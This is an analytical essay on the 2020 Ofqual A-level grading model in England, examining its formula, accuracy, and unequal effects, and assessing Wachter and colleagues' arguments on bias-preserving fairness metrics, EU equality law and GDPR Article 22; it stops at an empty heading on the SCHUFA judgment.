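# Sandra Wachter on the 2020 A-level grading algorithm and automated public decisions

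## How the 2020 A-level grades were calculated and withdrawn

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, works on data ethics and the law of algorithms and artificial intelligence. She studies when computed decisions treat people unfairly and what those people can do about it. In 2020 the pandemic stopped nearly 275,000 students in England from sitting A-levels, the exams that students take at about age 18 and that most university offers depend on. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications and exams in England, designed a statistical model to produce most of the grades instead, but abandoned the results that August within days of issuing them. Wachter has used the episode to argue that such a system can be unfair while working exactly as designed.

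### What ministers asked for

On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that schools would close to most pupils and that the summer exams would be cancelled. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved. A formal direction to Ofqual on 31 March limited how generous the regulator could be. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the interim report published with the results, Williamson asked that standards hold as far as possible and that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

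Schools submitted a centre assessment grade for every student in every subject, which was the grade the school judged that the student would most likely have achieved ("centre" is the exam boards' word for a school or college). They also ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

Under the teachers' grades, 37.7% of A-level entries would have earned an A or A*, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a "good day". Schools also differed in how generously they graded, and with the country in lockdown, nobody had trained teachers to a common standard.

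Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students much more than the grades they estimated. In earlier research, teachers' estimates had matched the actual grade only about half the time, but the correlation between estimated and actual grades ran from 0.76 to 0.85, which suggests that teachers rank a class fairly well even when their estimates are too high. Ofqual therefore kept the rank order and discarded the estimated grades for most students. Teachers' grades still counted, fully or in part, only where a school entered few students in a subject.

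### The formula

Ofqual's standardisation model set how many of each grade a school could receive in a subject. It first pooled the results of everyone who took the subject there from 2017 to 2019 and calculated the share who got each grade or better.

Ofqual then adjusted that record for the strength of the 2020 class, using results in GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16. It sorted past students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and recorded how each band performed in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band. Ofqual used these national rates to predict results for a school's past students and for its 2020 students. The difference between the two predictions measured how much stronger or weaker the 2020 class was.

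For each grade, the model combined these figures as follows:

**P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)**

- **P** is the share of the 2020 class due to receive that grade or better.
- **C** is the share of the school's 2017–2019 students who achieved it.
- **q** is the share of the 2020 class whom the national pattern predicts to achieve it, given their GCSEs.
- **p** is the same prediction for the school's past students.
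- **r** is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, taking the lower of the past and current figures.

The expression simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). For a school with no GCSE records, r = 0 and the formula gives the school's past results. The formula uses GCSE results only for the class as a whole, not for individual students, and it does not use teachers' predicted grades.

Suppose a class has 50 students, at a school where 10% of past students got an A or better. The national pattern predicts 15% for this class and 10% for the past ones, and r is 0.8. Then P = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × (10% + 15% − 10%) = 14%, which is seven students. The model gives the seven highest-ranked students an A or better. The eighth gets a B, whatever grade the teacher predicted.

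A later step could still change that student's grade. The exam boards turned each position in the ranking into an artificial mark, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade and a provisional A boundary at 500. They pooled the marks nationally and moved the boundaries until the results matched a national prediction for the subject. Suppose P in the same class is 4% for an A* and 40% for a B or better. Ofqual's spacing rule then gives the seventh student 510 marks and the eighth about 496. If the national A boundary falls to 495, the eighth student gets an A after all, and if it rises to 511, the seventh loses theirs, whatever grades their teacher predicted.

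Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". Paulden's *A cutting re-mark* (2020), in the Royal Statistical Society's magazine *Significance*, pointed out that the model contained no machine learning or artificial intelligence. People wrote every step by hand, and anyone with the data could check the arithmetic above on paper.

### Students the formula served badly

The method clearly disadvantages an outstanding student at a school with a modest record. If nobody there got an A* in three years, C is zero at that grade. Even with top GCSE marks and a confident teacher, the best student in the 2020 class then gets an A* only if the class's GCSE results raise P enough to round up to one person, or if the national grade boundaries happen to move in the student's favour.

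Improving schools had a related complaint, because a three-year average pulled their grades down towards their earlier results. Ofqual had considered giving credit for a rising trend but decided against it, citing a study of GCSE results in which only 0.8% of schools and colleges had beaten the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a fair reason to doubt that trends generally continue, but it does little for students at schools that really were improving.

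Paulden, who had a stake in the matter as a governor of a specialist maths school, found a subtler fault in the correction q − p. It uses the national relationship between GCSEs and A-levels, even at schools whose students regularly do better than that relationship predicts. In Paulden's hypothetical school, students do one grade better at A-level than their GCSEs predict, and the 2020 class is stronger than usual. The formula adds the extra grades in the wrong part of the scale, and the school's advantage shrinks from one grade to about 0.65 of a grade.

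Rounding could also give the lowest-ranked student a U (ungraded, a fail), because a predicted share of U grades that amounted to less than one student could be rounded up to one. Paulden noted that this could happen even at a school with no history of low grades, if its 2020 class had weaker GCSEs than earlier classes.

### The exception for small classes

Teachers' grades counted only in small groups (a group being one school's entry in one subject), because a few past results are too little to base a prediction on. Ofqual measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of its 2020 entry and the total entry in its historical data, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Students in groups below 5 received their centre assessment grades. From 5 to 15, the model blended the teachers' distribution of grades with the statistical one, giving the teachers' grades less weight as size increased,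 and above 15 it gave them none. Based on the 2019 entries, just over half of all A-level groups had a size of 15 or less, but they contained only about a fifth of the students.

These thresholds apply to the harmonic mean of one year's entry and three years' combined entries, not to class size. At a school that enters the same number of students every year, that mean is one and a half times the class size. A steady class of three therefore kept its teacher's grades outright, and a steady class of ten was exactly at the threshold where teachers' grades stopped counting.

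Because teachers' grades tended to be high, the exception raised results wherever small classes were common. In music, 69% of schools and colleges fell below the lower threshold, and the national share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points on 2019. In psychology, 8% fell below the threshold, and the share rose by half a percentage point.

Paulden also observed that small classes are more common in private schools, and suspected that larger classes "took the hit" to keep the national total down. But according to Ofqual, it considered marking larger classes down to compensate, rejected the idea as unfair to them, and let the total rise. Results in almost every subject were above the national prediction, which fits Ofqual's account. Students in large classes still lost ground relative to those in small ones, with whom they were competing for university places.

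### What happened to the grades

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. Most fell by one grade and 3.5% of the total fell by two or more. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% where they were. Nationally the share of A and A* grades still rose by 2.4 points on 2019, but the rise was uneven. Ofqual broke it down by type of school, counting only those with entries in all three years from 2018:

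| Type of school or college | A or A*, 2019 | A or A*, 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private (independent) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual attributed the differences to normal year-to-year variation. That is hard to accept for the top row, since no type of school had moved by more than 1.9 points the year before. But the contrast with state schools depends on the measure. Private schools started from a much higher base, so their relative gain was about 11%, hardly more than the 10% at comprehensives. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools. The colleges have the clearest grievance, because their results at the top grades barely improved, in points or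 in proportion. They tend to teach large classes, which probably explains much of this.

### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested the model by having it predict the 2019 results from earlier years and comparing its predictions with students' actual grades. It predicted the right A-level grade 68% of the time in history, 65% in biology, 61% in maths, 50% in French and 42% in German. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, it was within one grade more than 90% of the time in 51 of 55 subjects.

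Ofqual judged this broadly comparable with ordinary marking, where two examiners may also disagree. Duong, a parent who had warned of the model's flaws, read the same chart differently in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, a post for the Higher Education Policy Institute. By Duong's reading, the calculated grades had a 25% to 50% chance of being wrong, and even the lower figure meant some 180,000 wrong A-level grades. The comparison with marking looks especially weak in maths, where Duong put the chance that a 2018 exam grade was correct at 96%. It is also inexact because examiners who disagree have at least read the student's answers, while the model had no answers to assess.

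A more basic weakness of the test was that Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam results, because teachers had not ranked them in 2019. The model therefore only had to predict how many students would get each grade. In 2020 it had to rely on teachers' rankings, which were good but far from perfect, so the true error rate was very likely higher for classes where the formula alone set the grades. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy claim assumed correct rankings, but when it described the test, the only limitation it named in using exam results for the ranking was tied marks. However, the test also left out the special treatment of small classes, where the statistics were weakest, so it may have understated accuracy for those classes.

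### Four days in August

Schools could not examine the model's formula or accuracy figures beforehand. Ofqual told them in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results days. It published the formula and accuracy figures on 13 August, the same day the A-level grades came out.

Within hours, heads of schools and colleges were protesting that the grades were erratic and in many cases made no sense. Students demonstrated in Westminster, and some prepared to go to court. On 17 August the authorities gave way and decided to award the centre assessment grades. A later notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) confirms the date. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

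## Wachter's argument that the algorithm worked as designed

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that nothing in the formula had gone wrong, contrary to what Johnson's phrase "mutant algorithm" implied. Mittelstadt is an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Russell was then at Amazon Web Services.

They open with Jade, a student with an impressive record who hoped to study mathematics at Cambridge but received a low grade from the model. They ask, "Did the system actually fail, or did it perform precisely as designed?" Ofqual built the model to bring the 2020 results into line with earlier ones, and it did. A system that reliably reproduces historical trends can still be unfair. A strong student at a school with strong results got a high grade, while other people's results capped the grade of an equally strong student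 at a weaker school.

This is the fullest statement of Wachter's view of the case found for this report. In *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems* (2021), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the paper, Wachter made the general argument without mentioning A-levels. Others had already made the basic point. Within days of the reversal, the IAPP (2020), an association of privacy professionals, commented in a newsletter that the algorithm "performed as it was designed". Wachter and colleagues also explained where the unfairness came from and argued that discrimination law is meant to address it.

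Whether the model worked as designed depends on which aim it is judged against. Williamson had asked for a national distribution of grades similar to earlier years', and the model came fairly close. He had also promised students the grade they would most likely have achieved, and the model did much worse at that, even in Ofqual's own favourable test. Some of its faults were technical. George Constantinides, a professor of digital computation at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that the adjustment for a class's earlier results was likely to disadvantage schools that are good at narrowing gaps in attainment, a complaint close to Paulden's. In *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Jones and Safak (2020) thought that a standardisation algorithm could in principle have been an effective solution. So "did not malfunction" is true only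 in the narrow sense that the calculation followed Ofqual's specification, parts of which were mistaken.

Wachter and colleagues also get some details wrong. They write that the model used a school's grades from the previous year, but it used three years of grades. They write that Ofqual gave the model Jade's own past results, but it used GCSE results only for the class as a whole. They also say that the model increased grades at small private schools, but it raised very few teachers' grades overall, and small classes gained mainly by keeping the generous grades their teachers had given. These errors don't weaken the argument about the cap. If anything, the cap was tighter than they describe, because Jade's own exam record could barely affect the result except by influencing where the teacher ranked Jade.

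### Technical bias and social bias

Wachter and colleagues call the cap a technical bias, meaning unfairness that a system adds to what was already in its data. They use "social bias" for inequality in society that accurate data reflect. In Jade's case, this means unequal access to good schools, tutoring, programmes for gifted children and parental help with schoolwork. The system did not malfunction, but they argue that it had a technical bias because Ofqual overlooked the inequality between schools and therefore designed a cap that made it worse for individual students. On their account, the authorities removed the technical bias when they restored teachers' grades, but left the social bias as it was.

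The claim about teachers' grades is too simple, because those grades may be biased as well. Wachter and colleagues themselves write that racial and gender bias may have affected how teachers assessed Jade, and they cite British research by Burgess and Greaves on the stereotyping of ethnic minorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic grading is not an answer to the challenges of the pandemic* described teachers' predictions as fairly accurate, but with caveats about high-achieving students from ethnic minorities. The calculated grades had the same weakness because they depended on teachers' rankings, so a teacher who underrated a student could lower both the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

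About 2% of grades still came from the model after the reversal, because students kept the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's. According to the Higher Education Policy Institute post *How might Ofqual have avoided this turmoil?*, 14.3% of final grades were A*, while teachers' grades alone would have produced 13.9%.

There is some reason to trust teachers' rankings more than the grades they assign. On Oxford University Press's blog (2020), an academic recalled that an admissions committee discounted a professor's yearly claim to have found the best student in 30 years, but accepted the professor's view of who was the best applicant from the professor's school. However, the committee also had the applicant's own test scores, while Ofqual's formula used no such score for the individual.

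Wachter and colleagues see three possible responses to algorithmic bias:

- Do nothing, which often widens existing inequality.
- Correct technical bias and accept society as it is as the baseline. Most research on fair machine learning has concentrated on this.
- Accept that the baseline is not neutral, and use statistics to expose inequality as a starting point for technical remedies and changes in policy.

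Letting the grades of 13 August stand would have meant doing nothing, and restoring teachers' grades was an attempt to correct the technical bias. Wachter and colleagues do not explain in their introduction what the more ambitious response would have required of Ofqual, and it is hard to see what Ofqual could have done that summer. A regulator cannot equalise schools in five months, and raising grades to compensate for poor schooling would have conflicted with the promise to award the grade each student would most likely have achieved.

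Ordinary exams have the same limitation, since badly taught students usually do worse in them. To that extent, the complaint about social bias applies to A-levels in any year. But exams give a student the chance to beat the school's record. William Tunstall-Pedoe, an entrepreneur who sold an AI company to Amazon, made the related point in CNBC's *How a computer algorithm caused a grading crisis in British schools* (2020) that an exam grade, unlike a prediction, is direct evidence of what one person could do on the day. This suggests a simpler diagnosis than Wachter's. The cap would have wronged Jade even in a country without ethnic or class inequality, so long as some schools had better results than others.

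### Fairness metrics that preserve a gap

The rest of the paper is about fairness metrics, the statistical tests developers use to check whether a system treats groups fairly. Wachter and colleagues call a metric bias preserving if a perfect classifier, which reproduces its past data without errors, always satisfies it, and bias transforming if a perfect classifier can fail it.

Suppose past data mark 40 of 100 people in group A as successes, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a classifier selects 90% of the people marked as successes and wrongly selects 10% of the others:

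| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the past data | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Successes selected | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Others selected by mistake | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Total selected | 42 | 26 | 16 |

The error rates are equal, so the classifier satisfies a metric called equalised odds. Most of the gap remains, and it shrank only because the classifier made mistakes. Equalised odds is bias preserving because a perfect classifier, which would select 40 and 20, would satisfy it and keep the whole gap. Demographic parity is bias transforming because it requires the same selection rate in both groups (34 from each, for example), and a perfect classifier would fail it here.

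Wachter and colleagues took 20 metrics from a 2018 review and classified 13 as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect predictions are possible without using an attribute such as race or sex.

Metrics that compare error rates are also hard to use in practice, because they require knowing the right answer for everybody. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. No one can calculate the A-level model's error rates for different groups in 2020, because the students never sat that summer's exams.

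Ofqual's model was not a trained classifier, and the paper's argument is less closely connected to it than the opening suggests. The connection depends on a footnote, which says that machine learning systems trained without any fairness constraint are also meant to replicate past decisions, so the same argument applies to them. Ofqual's formula had the same purpose.

Wachter and colleagues also do not think that equal selection rates are always better. A bank that enforced them blindly might lend to people who could not repay because past inequality had kept their salaries low. Some of those borrowers would go bankrupt, which would make the inequality worse. Wachter and colleagues value bias-transforming metrics because using them requires somebody to decide openly which differences between groups are acceptable.

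### The link to equality law

Wachter and colleagues connect the two kinds of metric to two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, whatever produced the differences between them. Equal error rates fit this idea, because people with the same label in the past data have the same chance of selection. Substantive equality aims to reduce historical disadvantage, which requires asking whether those labels were fair. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality. The UK's Equality Act 2010 put the relevant EU directives into national law.

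Their main evidence is the ban on indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a legally protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A minimum height for job applicants, for instance, excludes more women than men. Once a claimant has shown such a disadvantage, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation. It must show either that there was no discrimination or that the rule had a legitimate aim and was a necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. A fire service, for example, can justify physical requirements on safety grounds.

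They argue that bias-preserving metrics make an organisation's position harder to defend at both stages. A claimant usually has to gather evidence of the contested rule's effects, but if a system's designers meant it to repeat past patterns, evidence that those patterns were unequal may be enough. The organisation then has to show that no less harmful method would have achieved its aim, but a bias-transforming metric might have done so.

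They recommend bias-preserving metrics for testing systems and do not say that the metrics are illegal. They also accept them for decisions where the correct answer is known exactly (as with a biopsy), where there is no historical inequality, or where the disparity already has a legal justification.

In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) give an example that supports this reading of the law. An employer who bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries may be discriminating indirectly against women, because the practice carries the existing pay gap forward. Using a school's past results could plausibly have a similar effect on its current students. Ofqual would then have had to justify using them. Keeping grades comparable from year to year is a legitimate aim, so the argument would probably have been about whether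 the cap was necessary to achieve it.

As a public body, Ofqual may also have had to act before anyone complained. Wachter and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, who believes that UK public bodies have a duty to take preventive measures where indirect discrimination is likely, but they consider the extent of such duties unsettled.

### Conditional demographic disparity

A year earlier, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) had argued that developers cannot simply program a system to comply with European discrimination law. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the disadvantage is and what evidence to admit. Developers can supply consistent statistics, and the paper proposed a measure for this purpose called conditional demographic disparity.

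The measure compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the people rejected. In the example above, group B makes up 26 of the 68 people selected (38%) but 74 of the 132 rejected (56%). The measure is "conditional" because the comparison is repeated among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

Suppose that 80 people in group A and 40 in group B went to schools with strong past results. The classifier selects half of the people from those schools and a tenth of everyone else. That gives 40 + 2 = 42 from group A and 20 + 6 = 26 from group B, the same totals as before. But among people from similar schools, the two groups have the same selection rate, so the conditional disparity is zero.

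This clears the system only if a school's past results are a fair reason for treating its students differently, which was the point in dispute in August 2020. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of condition is political and that developers may pick one that suits them. They propose that organisations publish the choice alongside the figures so that others can challenge it.

The example also shows that the two kinds of metric are less distinct than their names suggest. Wachter and colleagues point out that choosing the past outcome itself as the condition gives equalised odds. A developer who chooses a condition closely related to past outcomes will be using a metric from the bias-transforming list but will preserve much the same gap.

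Amazon adopted the measure in its toolkit for detecting bias, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2021). The adoption shows that the measure is usable but is not an independent endorsement, given Russell's job at Amazon Web Services.

### Evidence on ethnicity and class

A claim of indirect discrimination needs a legally protected group that did worse. Wachter and colleagues write that ethnic minority and poorer students disproportionately had their grades lowered. They give no figures, and the source they cite is an article in the online magazine UnHerd (2020). They reason that the model lowered grades at larger state schools, which have historically taught a larger proportion of ethnic minority students.

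That is a reason to suspect a difference between ethnic groups, but not evidence of one, because we can't tell from differences between types of school which students within them lost out. The gap between types of school also depends on the baseline. State schools lost many grades relative to their teachers' estimates, but compared with 2019, top grades at comprehensives rose proportionally nearly as much as those at private schools. And if teachers had been more generous to one group of students than to another, that group would have lost more grades even under a perfect model.

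A better test would compare teachers' grades, calculated grades and previous years' results by ethnicity, among students with similar GCSEs in classes of similar size. This would apply Wachter's own measure. The claim about ethnicity may well be right, but one magazine article is not enough to establish it.

Other commentators also made the claim about poorer students. In *Don't blame an algorithm*, an article for the education magazine *Tes*, Luckin (2020) wrote that most of the students marked down came from disadvantaged backgrounds. *UK exam U-turn exposes algorithms' deep flaws*, a Reuters Breakingviews column, made the more cautious claim that the downgrades disproportionately affected pupils from disadvantaged schools, which fits the way the cap worked.

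But proof that poorer students lost out would not have been enough for a discrimination claim, because social class is not a protected characteristic in the Equality Act 2010. EU directives do not cover socio-economic background either, as Weerts and colleagues note, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does list social origin and property. Days after the reversal, Thomas (2020) called for new protection on this ground in *Algorithms and Equality*, a post for the Institute for the Future of Work. Without such protection, a student in Jade's position would have had to connect the lost grade to ethnicity or another protected characteristic, and the paper's evidence for that connection is its weakest.

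### Objections to tying metrics to law

Weerts and colleagues doubt that metrics can settle legal questions. If a developer asks what value a fairness metric must have for a system to be lawful, the answer is usually that it depends. Claimants can raise a presumption of discrimination without any statistics, and an organisation can justify a disparity that looks bad statistically. They also think lawyers tend to overestimate what technical fixes can do. Their subtitle, *Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, is in tension with the end of *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, where Wachter and colleagues offer developers a checklist of four yes-or-no questions for choosing a metric.

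In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on three standard datasets, constraining some of them towards demographic parity. They measured the results with both demographic parity and Wachter's conditional measure, and found that the constraint performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that a decision made with AI can be legally fair, depending on the case and the justification.

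Wachter and colleagues had published a good defence of conditional demographic disparity before either paper appeared. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, they described judges' freedom to interpret the law as intentional and valuable, and offered the measure as evidence for a judge to weigh. Weerts and colleagues credit Wachter and colleagues with showing that the contextual nature of the law rules out automation.

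The reply works less well for the later paper's pairing of metrics with ideas of equality. Wachter and colleagues say that conditional demographic disparity serves formal equality, because it compares like with like, and also substantive equality, because it reveals remaining differences between groups. A developer cannot tell from the type of metric alone whether a court would accept a system. The classification is more useful as a warning that anyone who relies on equal error rates has accepted the past data as fair, perhaps without considering whether they are.

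## Whether the grades were automated decisions under Article 22

Data protection law gave students another argument that did not depend on ethnicity or any other protected characteristic. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an EU law that still applied in the UK in August 2020. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises, all of which require safeguards.

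Courts had said little about what this meant. An IAPP article published just after results day traced the right back to a 1995 EU directive and observed that people had hardly ever used it. In his speech *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Lord Sales (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrongly described Article 22 as having no earlier equivalent, but he was right that organisations depend heavily on the regulator's guidance because there are so few reported cases.

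### Was there a decision about a person?

Ofqual wrote in a privacy impact statement that it profiled the school or college, not individual candidates. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of a human being, so a forecast of a school's results might fall outside the definition.

Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a lack of profiling would not take the grades outside it. In any case, the process ended with a grade for a named student, and a school's record becomes an assessment of a student once it limits the grade that student can get.

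It is less clear whose decision it was. Ofqual specified the model, but the exam boards ran it and issued the grades. The IAPP article concluded that students might have to exercise the right against the board, while the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked in *Potential data protection challenges to A Level results* whether they could approach Ofqual directly. This uncertainty affects where a student should have sent a complaint, but not whether the grade was a decision.

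### Was it based solely on automated processing?

Ofqual's defence rested on this test. Ofqual pointed to human involvement before and after the calculation. Teachers had assessed and ranked their students, other staff at the school had signed off the results, and the model never changed the ranking. Afterwards, exam board staff would check the outcomes subject by subject, look at individual schools "where appropriate" and investigate anomalies. A responsible officer at the board could refuse to sign off the awards. Ofqual therefore described the model as supporting human intervention.

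The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, did not rule on whether the grades were automated decisions under Article 22. In a statement printed in full in Computer Weekly's *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal*, it relayed Ofqual's position that "automated decision-making does not take place when the standardisation model is applied". The ICO added that the law requires fair processing even where decisions are not automated, and told students to complain to the exam boards first.

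*A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, called the statement odd because Ofqual's own document said that the process had "automated elements as well as human elements". The statement and the document can be reconciled if Ofqual meant only that no *solely* automated decision took place, but the ICO repeated the broader claim without explaining it. The post also doubted whether the ICO could send people to the exam boards first, since the GDPR obliges the ICO to handle complaints and sets no such condition.

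The weak point in Ofqual's argument is that the model, not the teachers, fixed which grades were available. In the class of 50 described earlier, the teacher's ranking determined who was in line for the seven grades of A or better, but the model set that number, and the teacher could not add an eighth even if the eighth-ranked student deserved it.

Another, more general objection is that virtually every real system uses some input produced by humans, so if such input were enough to escape Article 22, the provision would cover very little. Prospect made this point when writing about a later government plan to abolish Article 22, using the Ofqual example, which it credited to the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Rebecca Williams and the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Cyndecka, a law academic at the University of Bergen, reached the same conclusion about another exam body's model, which used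 grades predicted by teachers, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*. Cyndecka treats the automated processing as the calculation of a result from the inputs, whoever supplied them.

Ofqual has a better answer to this than most organisations would. A teacher's ranking was a professional judgment about a particular student, made for this purpose, unlike an income or a postcode that a computer happens to pick up. Moving a student up the list could also change the grade. If any human judgment that affected the outcome were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, Ofqual's argument would succeed.

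But the article concerns what the *decision* was based on, and teachers did not decide the grades. They submitted their rankings without knowing how many of each grade the model would allow, and had no power to alter the result. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The exam boards' staff had the authority, but Ofqual described them as checking subjects and sometimes schools, not individual students, and its description did not mention them looking at any student's work.

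Stephanie Lees, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Exam results put reliance on algorithms in the spotlight*, thought that the level of human intervention by teachers and exam boards, and through appeals, could decide the question. On that approach, the answer depends on the size of a student's group. Students in the smallest groups kept their teachers' grades, which were human decisions. For students in groups above the upper threshold, there is a strong argument that the decision was solely automated. The answer is least clear for students in groups between these sizes.

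### Did it have legal or similarly significant effects?

The significant-effect test is the easiest to meet. A-level grades decide whether most applicants can take up a university offer, and Computer Weekly reported that thousands had missed out on places they wanted. The 2018 guidelines list effects on access to education, such as university admission, as an example of a significant effect. In its privacy statement, Ofqual did not argue that the effects were too minor to count.

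It could have argued that universities, not exam boards, turned students away. But a grade is also a qualification, which employers and universities may look at for years. And if an offer depends on an A, the university can reject an applicant who gets a B without considering anything else.

### Did an exception apply?

Contract and consent were not realistic options. Sales noted that public bodies carrying out public functions generally have no contract to rely on, and that the GDPR's recitals discourage them from relying on consent because the two sides are so unequal in power. Pannone Corporate's *A for algorithm or U for unfair?*, another law firm's commentary, concluded that none of the three exceptions applied.

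In its *Privacy notice* (2020), Ofqual relied on its public task and cited an Act of 2009 that requires it to secure qualifications that reliably indicate knowledge and to promote public confidence in them. That probably gave Ofqual a lawful basis for processing the data, but Article 22's exception for legal authorisation requires a law that authorises the automated decision itself and lays down suitable safeguards.

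How explicit the authorisation must be is uncertain. Sales described *Khan Properties v HMRC*, a 2017 case in which a computer had issued a £100 penalty for a late tax return. The tribunal held that this was not allowed, because the tax statute required an officer to make the decision, whereas social security law expressly let a computer do so. Parliament later changed the tax law. If courts took the same approach to exams, a general duty to maintain reliable qualifications would seem weak authority for automated grading. But Sales also suggested that public bodies might have an implied power to automate where this is reasonably incidental to their functions. With exams cancelled and hundreds of thousands of grades to issue, Ofqual could have made a reasonable case that it had such a power.

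### Were the safeguards in place?

Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 set out the UK's safeguards for decisions authorised by law. The organisation had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision. The person then had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated.

Because Ofqual denied that the decisions were solely automated, the exam boards had no reason to send such notices. This was risky because, if a court had rejected the denial, the boards could not easily have relied on authorisation by law, which would have required them to show that they had followed section 14. Appeals through schools would not have made up for a failure to do so unless they let a student obtain a fresh human decision on the grade.

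A student in a large class had the stronger argument, but could still have lost. No court decided the question. A proposed judicial review included automated decision-making among its grounds, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, but ministers and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades three days after the claimant's lawyers wrote to Ofqual. A spokesperson told GRC World Forums afterwards that the ICO's enquiries were continuing. The few calculated grades that still stood were higher than the teachers' own, so the students who kept them had little reason to sue.

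### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

Norway's data protection regulator had meanwhile taken a different approach in a similar case. The International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO), which runs a school-leaving diploma in more than 150 countries, had also cancelled its 2020 exams. Its model combined coursework, teachers' predicted grades and a "school context" factor based on past data. This factor was the same for all students at a school who took a subject at the same level.

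On 8 August 2020 the regulator issued a draft decision ordering the IBO to redo the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng explained in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that the decision relied on the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accuracy. The regulator considered it unfair to adjust a student's grade according to how earlier students at the school had done, a practice that also penalised schools new to the programme. It found the grades inaccurate because the school's record might not reflect the student's ability, and the method opaque because the IBO had not disclosed how much weight each factor carried.

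These principles apply whether or not a decision is automated, so the regulator did not need to decide what "solely" means. The same reasoning closely fits the A-level grades. If anything, the IBO had the stronger defence, because external examiners had marked its students' coursework, while Ofqual's formula used no work by the individual student. Ofqual was more transparent because it published its formula, though only on results day. The IBO had submitted its model to Ofqual before using it.

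The comparison is limited because the decision was only a draft. The IBO revised its results on 17 August and promised that nobody's grade would fall. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), the IBO's lawyers denied any breach and argued that the case belonged to the ICO because the relevant operations were in Cardiff. Cyndecka's statement that the IBO had "clearly infringed" the GDPR therefore went further than any final ruling. The dispute continued in December, when Mishcon de Reya announced that it was acting for students challenging the awards on data protection grounds.

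### Wachter's reading of Article 22

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi warned that the word "solely" in Article 22 created a loophole, because any human involvement at all might take a decision outside the article. The European Parliament had proposed covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text kept only "solely".

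The paper also found that the article could be read as a ban or as a right to object. Under a ban, an organisation must make sure that an exception applies before it automates a decision. Under a right to object, it can go ahead until somebody complains. Countries had already disagreed about this under the 1995 directive.

Wachter does not appear to have publicly applied either point to Ofqual, so applying them here is an inference. Ofqual's defence fits the loophole well, since Ofqual relied on human involvement without showing that anyone had judged the individual grade. Under the Parliament's wording, that defence would almost certainly have failed for large classes, where the calculation plainly predominated.

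Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object would also have mattered in August 2020. If it is a ban, the exam boards broke the law as soon as they issued the grades, assuming that the decisions were solely automated and no exception applied. A right to object would have suited this decision poorly, because hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning, and each would have had to find out about the right and use it in the few days when universities were filling their places.

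But the paper does not show that Wachter would have expected students to win. Calling "solely" a loophole means accepting that an organisation might use it to avoid Article 22. On that reading, Article 22 was a doubtful basis for a claim because of its weak wording, however unfair the grades were.

### The SCHUFA judgment

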